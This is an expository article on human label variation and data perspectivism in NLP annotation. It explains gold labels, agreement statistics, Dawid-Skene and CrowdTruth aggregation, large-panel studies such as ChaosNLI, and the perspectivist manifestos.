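# Data perspectivism and human label variation: the case against gold-standard annotation, and the case for convergent labels in assistant training

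## How gold-standard labels are made and how agreement is measured

Supervised machine learning depends on labeled examples. To build a program that recognizes hateful posts, a team collects posts, pays annotators to label each one, and trains a model to reproduce their labels. In natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, teams usually store a single "gold" label for each example and grade models against it. When annotators disagree, the team settles on one answer and treats the others as mistakes.

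Since about 2021, a number of NLP researchers have argued against this practice under the name of perspectivism. They hold that differing labels often carry information about the text or its readers, and that datasets should at least keep them. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) gave the phenomenon its usual name. Human label variation is variation among labels that are all plausible, as opposed to slips of attention. Plank avoided the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the views cannot all be valid. The argument has since been extended to AI assistants, which developers train on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. For assistants, there is also a serious case for the opposite policy, that annotators should converge on one standard. Both positions are reactions to an ordinary procedure for making labels.

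### From guidelines to a gold label

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a dataset of 240,000 tweets, all posted on a single day in September 2022. Its annotation guidelines allow three labels. A tweet is hateful if it promotes violence against people, or attacks, abuses or threatens them, because of a perceived characteristic such as gender or race. It is offensive if it contains insults or profanity without being hateful, and otherwise neutral. The paper gives "Greens are vermin", translated from German, as an example of hateful content, because the team counts support for a political party as a relevant characteristic. A reader who had only the definition might be unsure whether party support qualifies.

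To reduce such hesitation, the team first trained its annotators. Each labeled 100 practice posts, and the exercise continued until their measured agreement reached a set threshold. Three annotators then labeled every tweet in their language or country, and the majority label became the gold label. All three agreed on 93.4% of tweets, and two of the three agreed on another 6.4%. For the remaining 0.2%, each annotator chose a different label, so there was no majority.

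Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Carla, label the tweet about the Greens. Ana and Ben choose "hateful" and Carla chooses "offensive". Under majority vote the gold label is "hateful", and a model trained on the gold labels gets no information about Carla's answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) notes that teams commonly average the answers on rating scales. If Ana and Ben rate the tweet's severity at 5 out of 5 and Carla rates it at 2, the gold score is 4, even though none of them gave that rating.

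Other teams send disputed items to an expert, a step known as adjudication. In *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media* (2020), Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues had two trained annotators label each of 20,000 tweets. The pairs disagreed on 4,478 of them, about 22%, and one of two experts, doctoral students who had written the guidelines, ruled on each case. In 347 cases the expert picked a category that neither annotator had chosen. The experts also chose "hostility" more often, in 35% of their decisions compared with 31.6% of the original labels on the disputed tweets. A majority vote among more annotators could have produced different labels for the same tweets.

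*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes a cheaper routine as the best practice of the time. The team writes guidelines, has two or more annotators label a sample, measures their agreement, and revises the guidelines until agreement is high enough. A single annotator then labels each remaining item. For most of the dataset, nobody knows whether a second annotator would have chosen a different label, and the agreement score from the sample is the only evidence that the labels are reliable.

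### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest score is percent agreement, the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. Its weakness is that people can agree by luck, and luck goes further when one label is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

Here A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator kept their own overall rate of "yes" and "no" but assigned labels without regard to the items. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

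Suppose Ana and Ben both label the same 100 posts as hateful ("yes") or not ("no"), and they agree on 80. If each says "no" 90 times, the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If each says "no" 50 times, it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

| | Each says "no" 90 times | Each says "no" 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "no" | 80 | 40 |
| Both say "yes" | 0 | 40 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
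| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | −0.11 | 0.60 |

Kappa is negative here because Ana and Ben each labeled ten posts hateful but had none in common. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, show that when one category is rare, kappa comes close to the share of one annotator's rare labels that the other annotator also gave. They defend this behavior because annotators could agree on the common label while paying little attention.

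Hate speech is an extreme case of class imbalance. In HateDay only 0.7% of tweets are hateful on average, and most of the rest are neutral, so a high rate of unanimity is easier to reach than it sounds. *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an example in which one of 100 posts is hateful. One annotator catches it and the other marks every post as harmless, so they agree on 99 posts, but kappa is 0.

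Skewed data can also lower kappa even when annotators are accurate. Passonneau and Carpenter imagine two annotators who are each right 90% of the time on a task where 95% of items belong to one category. They assume observed agreement of 0.9 and get a kappa of −0.053. That seems too low. If the two err independently, they agree 82% of the time and kappa is about 0.25, which is still a poor score for such accurate annotators.

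Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, with disagreement in place of agreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and D_e is the disagreement expected between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For Ana and Ben, alpha is nearly identical to kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and lets researchers count some disagreements as worse than others. A team might set the distance between "hateful" and "neutral" at 1 and between "hateful" and "offensive" at 0.5. The choice of distances can matter a good deal. HateXplain is a dataset of 20,148 posts with three annotators each. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) found that 42.6% of the disputed posts in HateXplain's test set divided annotators only between "hateful" and "offensive".

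The threshold for good agreement is a matter of convention. Computational linguists adopted a rule from content analysis that values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. Krippendorff later called even 0.8 a low standard, while many medical researchers accept 0.4. Artstein and Poesio describe the choice of threshold as "little more than a black art". HateDay's annotators had to reach an alpha of 0.7 in training. HateXplain's alpha, which *SGHateCheck* (2024) reports as 0.46, would meet the medical threshold but not the linguistic one.

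### What a low score leaves open

The kappa of −0.11 on the 100 posts could have several causes. Perhaps Ana and Ben were both careless and marked ten posts each more or less at random. Perhaps the twenty disputed posts were jokes and replies taken out of their conversations, where either reading was fair and the two happened to choose different ones. Or Ana may count attacks on a religion as hateful but not attacks on a party, while Ben does the reverse, and the sample held ten posts of each kind. Kappa depends only on the counts, which are the same in all three cases, so no kappa threshold can distinguish them.

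Extra annotators are of limited help. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that when three people label a post, a two-to-one split may mean only that one of them misread it. They therefore also looked at the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. On posts disputed between "hateful" and "offensive", 73.1% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words. This makes misreading a less likely explanation for most of those splits, but it doesn't show whether the annotators' thresholds differed because of their backgrounds or for private reasons.

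The cause of disagreement also matters for training. Artstein and Poesio report simulations by Dennis Reidsma and Jean Carletta in which models could learn well from very noisy labels as long as the disagreements had no pattern. Patterned disagreement harmed the models even when agreement was high, because a model can learn the pattern. An agreement score is therefore a poor guide to whether data will train a good model.

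A high agreement score does not prove that the labels are right. Two annotators who share a prejudice will agree, and so will two who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

### The Dawid and Skene model

Majority vote gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses this by modeling each annotator's errors. It considers several doctors who take the same patient's history and record different answers, when nobody knows the true one. The model assumes that each item has a true label, which nobody observes, and that each annotator has an error table. The table gives the probability of each answer for each possible true label, such as the probability that the annotator labels a post "hateful" when it is not.

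If the true labels were known, the error tables would be easy to work out by counting. If the tables were known, the true labels would be easy to infer. The method, called expectation-maximization or EM, alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess for every post, such as its share of votes. A post with two votes out of three for "hateful" starts at 0.67.
2. Estimate the error tables as if the guesses were right. The post at 0.67 counts as two-thirds of a hateful post and one-third of a harmless one in each annotator's table. Average the guesses over all posts to estimate how common hateful posts are.
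3. Recompute each post's probabilities. For each possible true label, multiply how common that label is by the probability, from the tables, of every answer the post received. Then scale the results so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter work through step 3 with figures that fit Ana, Ben and Carla, if the only question is whether a post is hateful. Say that 20% of posts are. Ana labels 75% of hateful posts "hateful", but also 40% of harmless ones. For Ben the rates are 65% and 30%, and for Carla 90% and 20%. Ana and Ben now say "hateful" and Carla says "not hateful":

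- hateful: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- not hateful: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768

After scaling, the probability that the post is hateful is 0.11. This result goes against the majority because Ana and Ben often raise false alarms, Carla rarely misses a hateful post, and hateful posts are uncommon. An annotator who answers "hateful" at the same rate whether or not a post is hateful has no effect on the result.

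The method is still in use. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it over majority vote when annotators have different patterns of error. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies it with two language models as the annotators and uses 400 human gold labels to anchor the first guess.

Its assumptions are strong, though. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) lists two of them: annotators behave the same way throughout, and their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If three people misread the same post because it is sarcastic, their errors are not independent. A later model, GLAD, adds a difficulty score for each item but still assumes that every item has a right answer.

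The remaining assumption, which perspectivists later rejected, is that every item has exactly one true label. Xu and Jurgens (2026) note in their survey, *Beyond Consensus*, that models of this family attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators and leave no room for an ambiguous item. If Carla has a considered view that attacks on parties are offensive rather than hateful, and most annotators disagree, the model will tend to record her view in her error table as a habit of missing hateful posts.

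### Soft and unaggregated labels

The tweet about the Greens can enter a dataset in other forms. Unaggregated labels keep one row per judgment: this tweet, Ana, hateful; this tweet, Ben, hateful; this tweet, Carla, offensive. Anyone with these rows can compute the majority vote later, which is not possible in reverse. A soft label records only the share of annotators who chose each category. For this tweet it is (0.67, 0, 0.33), with the categories in the order hateful, neutral, offensive. Because the soft label does not record that Carla differed, researchers cannot use it to check whether she differs in the same way on every tweet about politics. It is also coarse, since with three annotators each share can only be zero, one-third, two-thirds or one.

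Soft labels are easy to confuse with the output of the Dawid and Skene model. In the yes-or-no version of the example, the soft label gives "hateful" 0.67 because two of the three annotators chose it. The model gives "hateful" 0.11, which is the estimated probability that it is the hidden correct answer. That estimate makes sense only if a single correct answer exists.

For AI assistants the item is usually a preference pair: two responses to the same prompt, A and B, with an annotator's label for the better one. Developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, which assigns each response a numerical score r, and then train the assistant to produce responses that score well. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which comes from a family of models that psychometricians and market researchers have used since the 1950s:

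P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. If Ana and Ben prefer A and Carla prefers B, the gap that best fits this pair on its own is about 0.69, whether Carla misclicked or wants something different from an assistant. What reward models learn from such splits in practice became a separate research question after 2022.

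## 2005 to 2020: evidence that disagreement persists when more people are asked

If annotators disagree only because they make mistakes, then with enough annotators one label should stand out on every item, and the remaining votes should be few and scattered. Two or three people usually label an item, which is too few to test this. Between 2005 and 2020, several teams used 15, 18, 50 and finally 100 annotators per item. Others looked for patterns in the disagreements between trained linguists.

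### Pronouns and parts of speech

Poesio and Artstein (2005), in *The Reliability of Anaphoric Annotation, Reconsidered*, had 18 students annotate a dialogue about moving freight by rail. The students marked whether each of its 151 noun phrases referred back to something earlier and, if so, to what. They had a manual and an hour of training, and could mark more than one referent when a phrase seemed ambiguous.

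At one point a speaker wants engine E2 to take a boxcar to Corning for oranges, and adds that "while it's there it should pick up the tanker". The first "it" could be the engine or the boxcar. Nine students marked the word as ambiguous, six chose the engine and three chose the boxcar. Poesio and Artstein call the ambiguity explicit when an annotator notices it. It is implicit when each annotator sees only one reading, and the ambiguity shows only because they choose different ones. Most annotation tasks allow one label per item, so they can reveal only implicit ambiguity.

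The students disagreed mostly where the dialogue allowed more than one reading. All 18 gave the same label to 45 of the 48 station names, while 15 of the 72 phrases in the first half were marked as ambiguous by at least one student. Poesio and Artstein counted 35 careless or mistaken judgments out of 1,296 in that half (2.7%) and attributed the other disagreements to real ambiguity, though they describe their count as subjective. *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (2026) provides better evidence on this point. It presents two datasets on human label variation, one of them about this kind of reference, in which annotators attached detailed comments to their choices.

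Linguists have classified words for centuries, but trained annotators still disagree about parts of speech, and their disagreements are too consistent to be random errors. Plank, Hovy and Søgaard (2014), in *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?*, had annotators with linguistics degrees tag newspaper text, transcribed speech and tweets, using 12 tags and no guidelines for hard cases. Two annotators tagged each of 500 sentences or tweets per type of text. They repeatedly disagreed about whether "stone" in "stone lion" is a noun or an adjective, and whether "my" in "my house" is a pronoun or a determiner. The rank correlation between the patterns of confusion was 0.64 for speech and newspapers and 0.87 for speech and tweets. A group of 177 lay annotators, recruited online, had similar trouble, though the correlation with the linguists' confusions on newspaper text was lower, at 0.49.

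Annotators can share a pattern because they make the same mistakes, so Plank and colleagues took 440 pairs of conflicting tags from the newspaper text and asked three linguists with doctorates whether each tag was plausible in its context. About 20% of the conflicts involved real errors, which amounts to less than 2% of all tags. The team then gave ten of the hard cases to nine members of linguistics faculties, who disagreed about the right analysis in eight of them.

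The rail dialogue and "my house" pose different problems, though. A listener who misunderstands what "it" refers to may send the wrong vehicle. Everybody understands "my house", and the linguists disagree only about the boundary between two categories. A guideline could settle that without losing any of the phrase's meaning, but Plank and colleagues object that it would bias models toward one linguistic theory.

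### The seven myths

Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty used observations like these to argue against gold labels in general. Their main task was medical relation extraction, in which annotators see a sentence with two highlighted terms and choose the relation it expresses between them, such as "treats" or "causes". When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every annotator chose "treats". Another sentence mentioned a wartime shortage of antibiotics and the use of DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Annotators split mainly between "treats" and "prevents", though on a quick reading the sentence expresses neither. The split is useful because it identifies a sentence that a model should not learn "treats" from.

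Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, list seven beliefs behind ordinary annotation that they consider myths:

1. Each item has one correct interpretation.
2. Disagreement among annotators is bad.
3. Detailed guidelines help.
4. One annotator per item is enough.
5. Experts make better annotators.
6. All items are equally good examples.
7. Labels stay valid once collected.

Aroyo and Welty tested some of these beliefs with experiments and offered only illustrations for others. To test how many annotators are enough, they had 10, 20 and 30 people label the same 30 sentences. The overall distribution of chosen relations was the same with 20 as with 30 but different with 10, and in further tests it settled at about 15. They also compared online annotators with medical specialists, who agreed with each other on only 30% of sentences. Where the specialists agreed, the most popular choice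 of 30 online annotators matched theirs 95% of the time. Overall accuracy was 0.81 for the online annotators and 0.79 for the specialists. The specialists were better at recognizing diagnoses (0.89 against 0.72) and much worse on the loose relation "associated with" (0.31 against 0.87). They also tended to mark relations they knew to be medically true but that the sentence did not express. Against the belief that labels stay valid, Aroyo and Welty offer only the example of how annotators would have described Osama bin Laden before and after 2001.

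They concede that detailed guidelines reduce disagreement, but they object to how the guidelines do it. The 2002 guidelines of one information extraction project told annotators to treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here" to escape the chaos of the capital counts as placing her in the capital, so annotators who follow the rule will agree on an odd label.

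Aroyo and Welty claim that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. The typhus sentences don't support so broad a claim, because a sentence can leave it unclear whether antibiotics treat typhus even though they plainly do.

In a later, larger study, *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2017) collected labels from 15 online annotators for each of 3,984 sentences, at $0.66 a sentence. Medical students labeled 975 of the same sentences, one student per sentence, at $2.00 a sentence. The team scored both groups with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. On the "cause" relation, the online labels scored 0.907 at their best cutoff and the students' labels 0.844, a difference that was not statistically significant. On "treat", the scores were 0.966 and 0.912, a significant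 difference.

To compute these scores, the team needed gold labels. It accepted a label when the students and the online annotators agreed, decided the other cases itself, and dropped 47 that it could not settle. Dumitrache and colleagues acknowledge that this removed the sentences their method was designed for. The comparison, which is between 15 people and one, shows that many cheap labels can match one expensive label. Because it doesn't test a majority vote among the 15, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from keeping the disagreement.

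### How CrowdTruth scores annotators, items and labels together

CrowdTruth is the method that Aroyo, Welty and their colleagues developed to replace the majority vote. In the medical task, each annotator's answer becomes a row of zeros and ones, with a position for each relation and two more for "none" and "other". Adding up the rows gives the vote counts for the sentence. One sentence describes a bone disease as a complication of kidney failure. It received ten votes for "cause", two for "symptom" and one each for three other relations. The score for a relation is its count divided by the length of the whole vector:

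score(cause) = 10 / √(10² + 2² + 1² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 0.97

"Symptom" gets 0.19. The sentence's clarity is its highest score for any relation. Aroyo and Welty treat each relation's score as the probability that the sentence expresses it, which is generous, since "cause" received only 10 of the 15 votes.

A low clarity score may mean that the sentence is vague or that careless people labeled it. To separate the two, Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues (2018), in *CrowdTruth 2.0*, compute scores for annotators, items and labels in a loop:

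1. Give every annotator, item and label a score of 1.
2. Score each item by the average agreement between pairs of its annotators. Pairs of high-scoring annotators count for more.
3. Score each annotator by multiplying two averages: agreement with the other individuals, and agreement with the combined answers of everybody else. Clear items count for more.
4. Score each label by how often a second annotator chooses it on an item where a first annotator did, with similar weights.
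5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the scores settle.

Take the tweet about the Greens, which Ana and Ben labeled "hateful" and Carla "offensive". One pair out of three agrees, so the tweet's first score is 0.33. Suppose that Ana and Ben later have scores of 0.9, based on all their work, and Carla has 0.5. The tweet's score becomes

(0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.47

and the weighted share for "hateful" is 1.8 / 2.3, or 0.78, instead of 0.67. Because the tweet still counts as unclear, Carla loses little by dissenting on it. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the opposite case, in which 19 of 20 annotators choose one label. There 171 of the 190 pairs agree, the item starts at 0.90, and the lone dissenter pays heavily.

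Unlike the Dawid and Skene model, CrowdTruth assumes no hidden true label, so an item can be unclear. But an annotator's score still depends on their average agreement with everyone who labeled the same items. Dumitrache and colleagues hope that comparing annotators one by one will reveal "communities of thought", but ten people in a hundred who share a consistent minority view will get low scores wherever they disagree with the other ninety, much as spammers would. Aroyo and Welty report that an early version was more than 90% effective at identifying low-quality annotators, while *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) gives an accuracy of 0.88 for the same 2013 experiment. Neither figure measures how often the method discards a sincere dissenter.

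### What a panel of three can miss

Fifteen annotators per item is unusual, and three is common. Suppose that 60% of people would say that a certain post is hateful, and a team picks three of them at random. A "no" majority needs at least two "no" votes:

3 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.352

So 35% of the time the gold label is "no", against the view of most people. The three are unanimous with probability 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28, and then the dataset holds no trace of a split. Larger panels help slowly:

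| Annotators | Chance of a "no" majority | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 28% |
| 5 | 32% | 9% |
| 15 | 21% | below 0.1% |
| 100 | 2% | practically zero |

Small panels can also exaggerate disagreement. If 90% of people would say yes, three annotators will still split 27% of the time. A two-to-one vote is therefore weak evidence of a real division, just as a unanimous vote of three is weak evidence of consensus. Telling a 60–40 item from a 90–10 item takes dozens of labels per item, and two teams collected that many for the same task.

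### Fifty judgments per sentence pair

The task was natural language inference, or NLI. An annotator reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the first sentence is about a woman on a beach with her feet in the water, "She is outside" is an entailment, "She is in her living room" is a contradiction, and "She has brown hair" is neutral. Researchers have long used NLI to test how well models understand language.

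Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 sentence pairs from each of five NLI datasets and showed every pair to 50 annotators. The annotators received short instructions and rated each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true" instead of choosing a label. Removing annotators who had rated too few pairs, or whose ratings bore little relation to anyone else's, left 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also rescaled each annotator's ratings so that a habit of using the ends of the slider would not count as disagreement.

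Their test for real disagreement looks at how the ratings for each pair are distributed. If each pair has one true value and people only miss it by accident, the ratings should form a single bell curve, wider for harder pairs. If people hold two different views, the ratings should form two humps. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several curves if needed. They then checked which model better predicted the ten ratings they had set aside, because a mixture can nearly always closely fit the data used to build it.

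For 20% of the pairs, the mixture had a second curve that accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. When the two models' predictions differed, the mixture's were usually better. One such pair depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and another on whether what a person "confesses" must be true. Most pairs needed only one curve, so on this evidence a single value is a fair summary for most pairs but misleading for about one in five.

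Annotators might disagree because isolated sentences leave them to imagine different circumstances. To test this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski made new pairs by replacing one word in a Wikipedia sentence with a related word, such as "boating" with "picnicking". Some annotators saw only the two words, some saw the two sentences, and some saw the whole paragraph before the altered sentence.

| What annotators saw | Variance of ratings | Advantage of the mixture over one curve |
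|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| Two sentences | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Paragraph and sentence | 0.56 | 0.22 |

Variance in people's judgments rose as they saw more context, from words to sentences to paragraphs. Part of the rise may be fatigue from reading longer texts. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski reply that fatigue should widen a single peak in the judgments, not create a second one. But when they tested for a second peak, paragraphs did not differ significantly from sentences. They call the study exploratory, and attribute the rise to people falling back on standard meanings when they see bare words, while a paragraph gives them more to draw different inferences from.

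The analysis treats each pair separately, so it can't show whether the same people group together across pairs. A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that stable differences between annotators, such as how strict they were, mattered as well as item ambiguity.

### ChaosNLI: one hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, kept the three ordinary labels and doubled the number of annotators. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items. About two-thirds of the items come from SNLI and MNLI, two standard NLI datasets with five original labels per item. From these datasets, Nie and colleagues chose items on which only three of the five labels matched the gold label. The remaining items are the full development set of αNLI, where annotators choose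 which of two events better explains how one situation led to another.

The team checked annotators' quality with easy items, on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. It could not use agreement on the real items as a check, since it wanted to measure disagreement on them. Candidates had to label five easy items correctly before starting, and about 40% of those for SNLI and MNLI failed. The team then mixed more easy items in with the real ones and blocked anyone whose accuracy on the easy ones fell below 75%. The remaining annotators got about 92% of them right, so slips alone could explain a minority of seven or eight in a hundred, but it is hard to explain a minority of 40 that way.

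| | SNLI | MNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,514 | 1,599 | 1,532 |
| Original labels per item | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| New majority differs from the gold label | 25.0% | 31.8% | 10.6% |
| A second 100 annotators give the same majority as the first | 94% | 86% | 97% |

The high rates of change for SNLI and MNLI apply to items chosen because the vote was close. The changed labels make up 3.8% and 5.1% of the whole development sets, counting only the items that the team relabeled. Changes on this scale are roughly what chance would produce, since an item that divides the population 60–40 will get the "wrong" majority from about a third of all five-person panels. They therefore don't show that people changed their minds. In one SNLI item, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones. Three of the original five annotators thought it followed that she was listening to music, but 93 of the new hundred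 chose "neutral". A panel of five would be that far off about three times in 1,000, so it can be expected to happen in a set of 10,000 items. Other items stayed divided. A hundred people split 50–50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute "is falling to safety".

The fourth row of the table is the most direct evidence that disagreement persists. For 200 items from each source, Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels per item from entirely different people. They compared the two soft labels using Jensen-Shannon distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. The average distance was 0.06 on SNLI and 0.07 on MNLI. The proportions were nearly the same even though the majority label changed on 14% of the MNLI items, so the soft label is more repeatable than the gold label when an item is closely divided.

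The language models of the time reproduced these proportions badly. The best distance any of them achieved was 0.22 on SNLI and 0.31 on MNLI. On MNLI, giving each label a probability of one-third did slightly better than every model. When Nie and colleagues sorted the items by how much people agreed, model accuracy fell from about 90% on the items with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least, hardly better than always guessing the most common label. Those models, such as BERT and RoBERTa, are long obsolete, but the same scoring problem can affect newer ones. If a model's remaining errors are mostly on divided items, a higher score means that it has become better at guessing the majority label from five annotators.

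Researchers still use ChaosNLI, including in *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which works on aligning large language models with ambiguous labels. Relabeling also continues to overturn some original labels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected five new labels for each of 225 items in which a picture replaces the first sentence. The original label was still the majority choice for 83% of contradictions, 71% of neutral items and 69% of entailments.

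### Stable disagreement and valid labels

If 40 of 100 annotators overlook a "not" in a long sentence, a second hundred will probably overlook it at about the same rate. The soft label will be stable, the ratings may well form two humps, and 40% of the labels will be wrong. Repeating an experiment with new people rules out accidents that vary from group to group, but not a mistake that a fixed share of people will always make.

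Checking validity requires different evidence, and only the two smallest of these projects gathered much of it. Poesio and Artstein went through the students' judgments themselves, and Plank and colleagues asked linguists about each disputed tag. The two large NLI studies give examples of divided items where both answers look reasonable, but neither estimates how common these are among all divided items. Later researchers asked annotators to explain their labels and then judged the explanations.

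These experiments also varied the number of people much more than the rules. Plank and colleagues withheld guidelines on hard cases, Aroyo and Welty kept theirs simple, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski deliberately kept theirs light. In doing so, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski sided with Christopher Manning in an old dispute about NLI. In 2005 Annie Zaenen and colleagues asked for a more precise definition of the task, including how much world knowledge annotators may use. Manning answered in 2006 that untrained people should judge naturally and that models should learn to infer as they do. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski accept that a strict rulebook might have controlled much of the disagreement they found. Such a rulebook would remove the variation needed to model how ordinary readers understand "swat", but a developer who wants a model to apply one fixed definition could reasonably write the rule and train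 annotators to follow it.

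## 2021 to 2023: the perspectivist manifestos and the objections to them

By 2020, experiments with up to 100 annotators per item had shown that adding annotators doesn't remove all disagreement. From 2021, several researchers, many of them at Italian universities, argued that machine learning should change its procedures accordingly. They published an online manifesto and a series of position papers, with some authors in common but different demands.

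### What the founding texts ask for

The Perspectivist Data Manifesto is an online statement whose main proponents include Valerio Basile, a computer scientist at the University of Turin. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) lists the manifesto's requests to other researchers: never to publish a dataset with aggregated labels alone, to promote perspectivist methods to colleagues and in the footnotes of their papers, and to send in links to relevant research and datasets. None of these requires a change to a model, so a team could publish individual labels and still train on the majority vote. The reasons given for the requests are more sweeping. Valette's critique of the movement, *What Does Perspectivism Mean?* (2024), quotes the manifesto's charge that aggregation and harmonization "destroy any personal opinion, nuance, and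 rich linguistic knowledge" that comes from annotators' backgrounds.

Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, focus on how researchers test models. Machine translation researchers have long accepted that a sentence has several good translations, and their scoring methods allow for this. Basile and colleagues want tests in tasks such as part-of-speech tagging and hate speech detection to allow for more than one answer too. They trace disagreement to the annotator, the item and the context, which includes the annotator's state at the time, since the same person may answer differently on another day. Other researchers had proposed cleaning up test sets or testing only on items that annotators agree about. Basile and colleagues reply that this would raise scores by hiding the difficulty of the task.

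One alternative they describe is to compare a model's probabilities with the soft label. The other is to predict each annotator's labels separately and average the accuracy. Suppose Ana and Ben agree on all 100 tweets and outvote Carla on 30. A model that reproduces the majority vote scores 100% against the gold labels. Against each person's labels it scores 100%, 100% and 70%, an average of 90%. A model can beat that average only by predicting different labels for different annotators on the same tweet.

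*Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Cabitza, Campagner and Basile, 2023; longer preprint, 2021) introduced the terms "weak" and "strong" perspectivism. In the weak form, a team collects many labels for each item but may still reduce them to one. Even a meeting of experts qualifies if everyone can speak before the group settles on an answer. In the strong form, the team keeps all the labels when it trains or tests models. The simplest way to do this is to copy each training example once per label, so that the tweet about the Greens appears twice as "hateful" and once as "offensive".

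This version of weak perspectivism is close to ordinary practice. HateDay also collected three labels per tweet and took the majority. Frenda and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for work that collects and analyzes individual labels but doesn't train or test models on them. Their sense is more useful, because under the broad one a team can count as perspectivist even if it deletes every dissenting label.

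Cabitza and colleagues also recommend letting annotators choose several labels or "none of these" and record how confident they are. For yes-or-no tasks, they suggest at least 12 annotators per item to get statistically significant majorities. With 12 people, the vote has to be at least 10 to 2 to be significant on a standard test. If 60% of the population would say "yes" to an item, a panel of 12 would reach a "yes" majority that large only about 8% of the time. A panel of 12 is therefore enough to confirm lopsided opinions but not close ones, and it is four times the size of HateDay's.

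In 2022, Plank tried to bring the research together. Researchers working on hate speech, inference and the first shared tasks were studying the same problem with little overlap and under different names, including "hard cases", "human uncertainty" and "contested labels". Plank's term, "human label variation", covers all of these, including cases where "disagreement" would wrongly suggest that someone had made a mistake. For example, two linguists who tag "stone" differently in "stone lion" may each accept the other's tag as defensible, and an annotator who finds an item unclear may have picked one of two labels that seemed equally good.

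The term has drawbacks, though. Plank's definition excludes slips of attention, so a 60–40 vote counts as human label variation only once somebody has established that both labels are plausible. "Variation" can also make a real conflict sound milder than it is. If Ana wants the tweet about the Greens removed and Carla wants it left up, they disagree, and a moderator can satisfy only one of them.

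Plank asks for more than the Manifesto does, covering data, training and testing. Plank wants teams to release individual labels, even if only for a small part of a dataset, along with details such as how long each annotation took. Plank also wants researchers to train models on the variation and evaluate them on more than accuracy against gold labels. Plank accepts gold labels where people nearly all agree, as on "Does this image contain a bird?" However, Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which annotators disagreed over whether a picture of a bird counts as a bird.

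### Four claims and the evidence they need

These texts make at least four separate claims, often side by side. Evidence for one of them may be worth little for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Disagreement is informative | Splits that recur with new annotators, or that predict something else, such as which items are hard |
| Some tasks have no single true label | Careful annotators who understand the question and the context still differ, and both sides have good reasons |
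| Majority vote silences minorities | Labels linked to annotators, showing that the same people or groups are outvoted more than chance or carelessness would explain |
| Models trained on all labels perform better | Comparisons on the same data, with a measure of performance that suits the purpose of the model |

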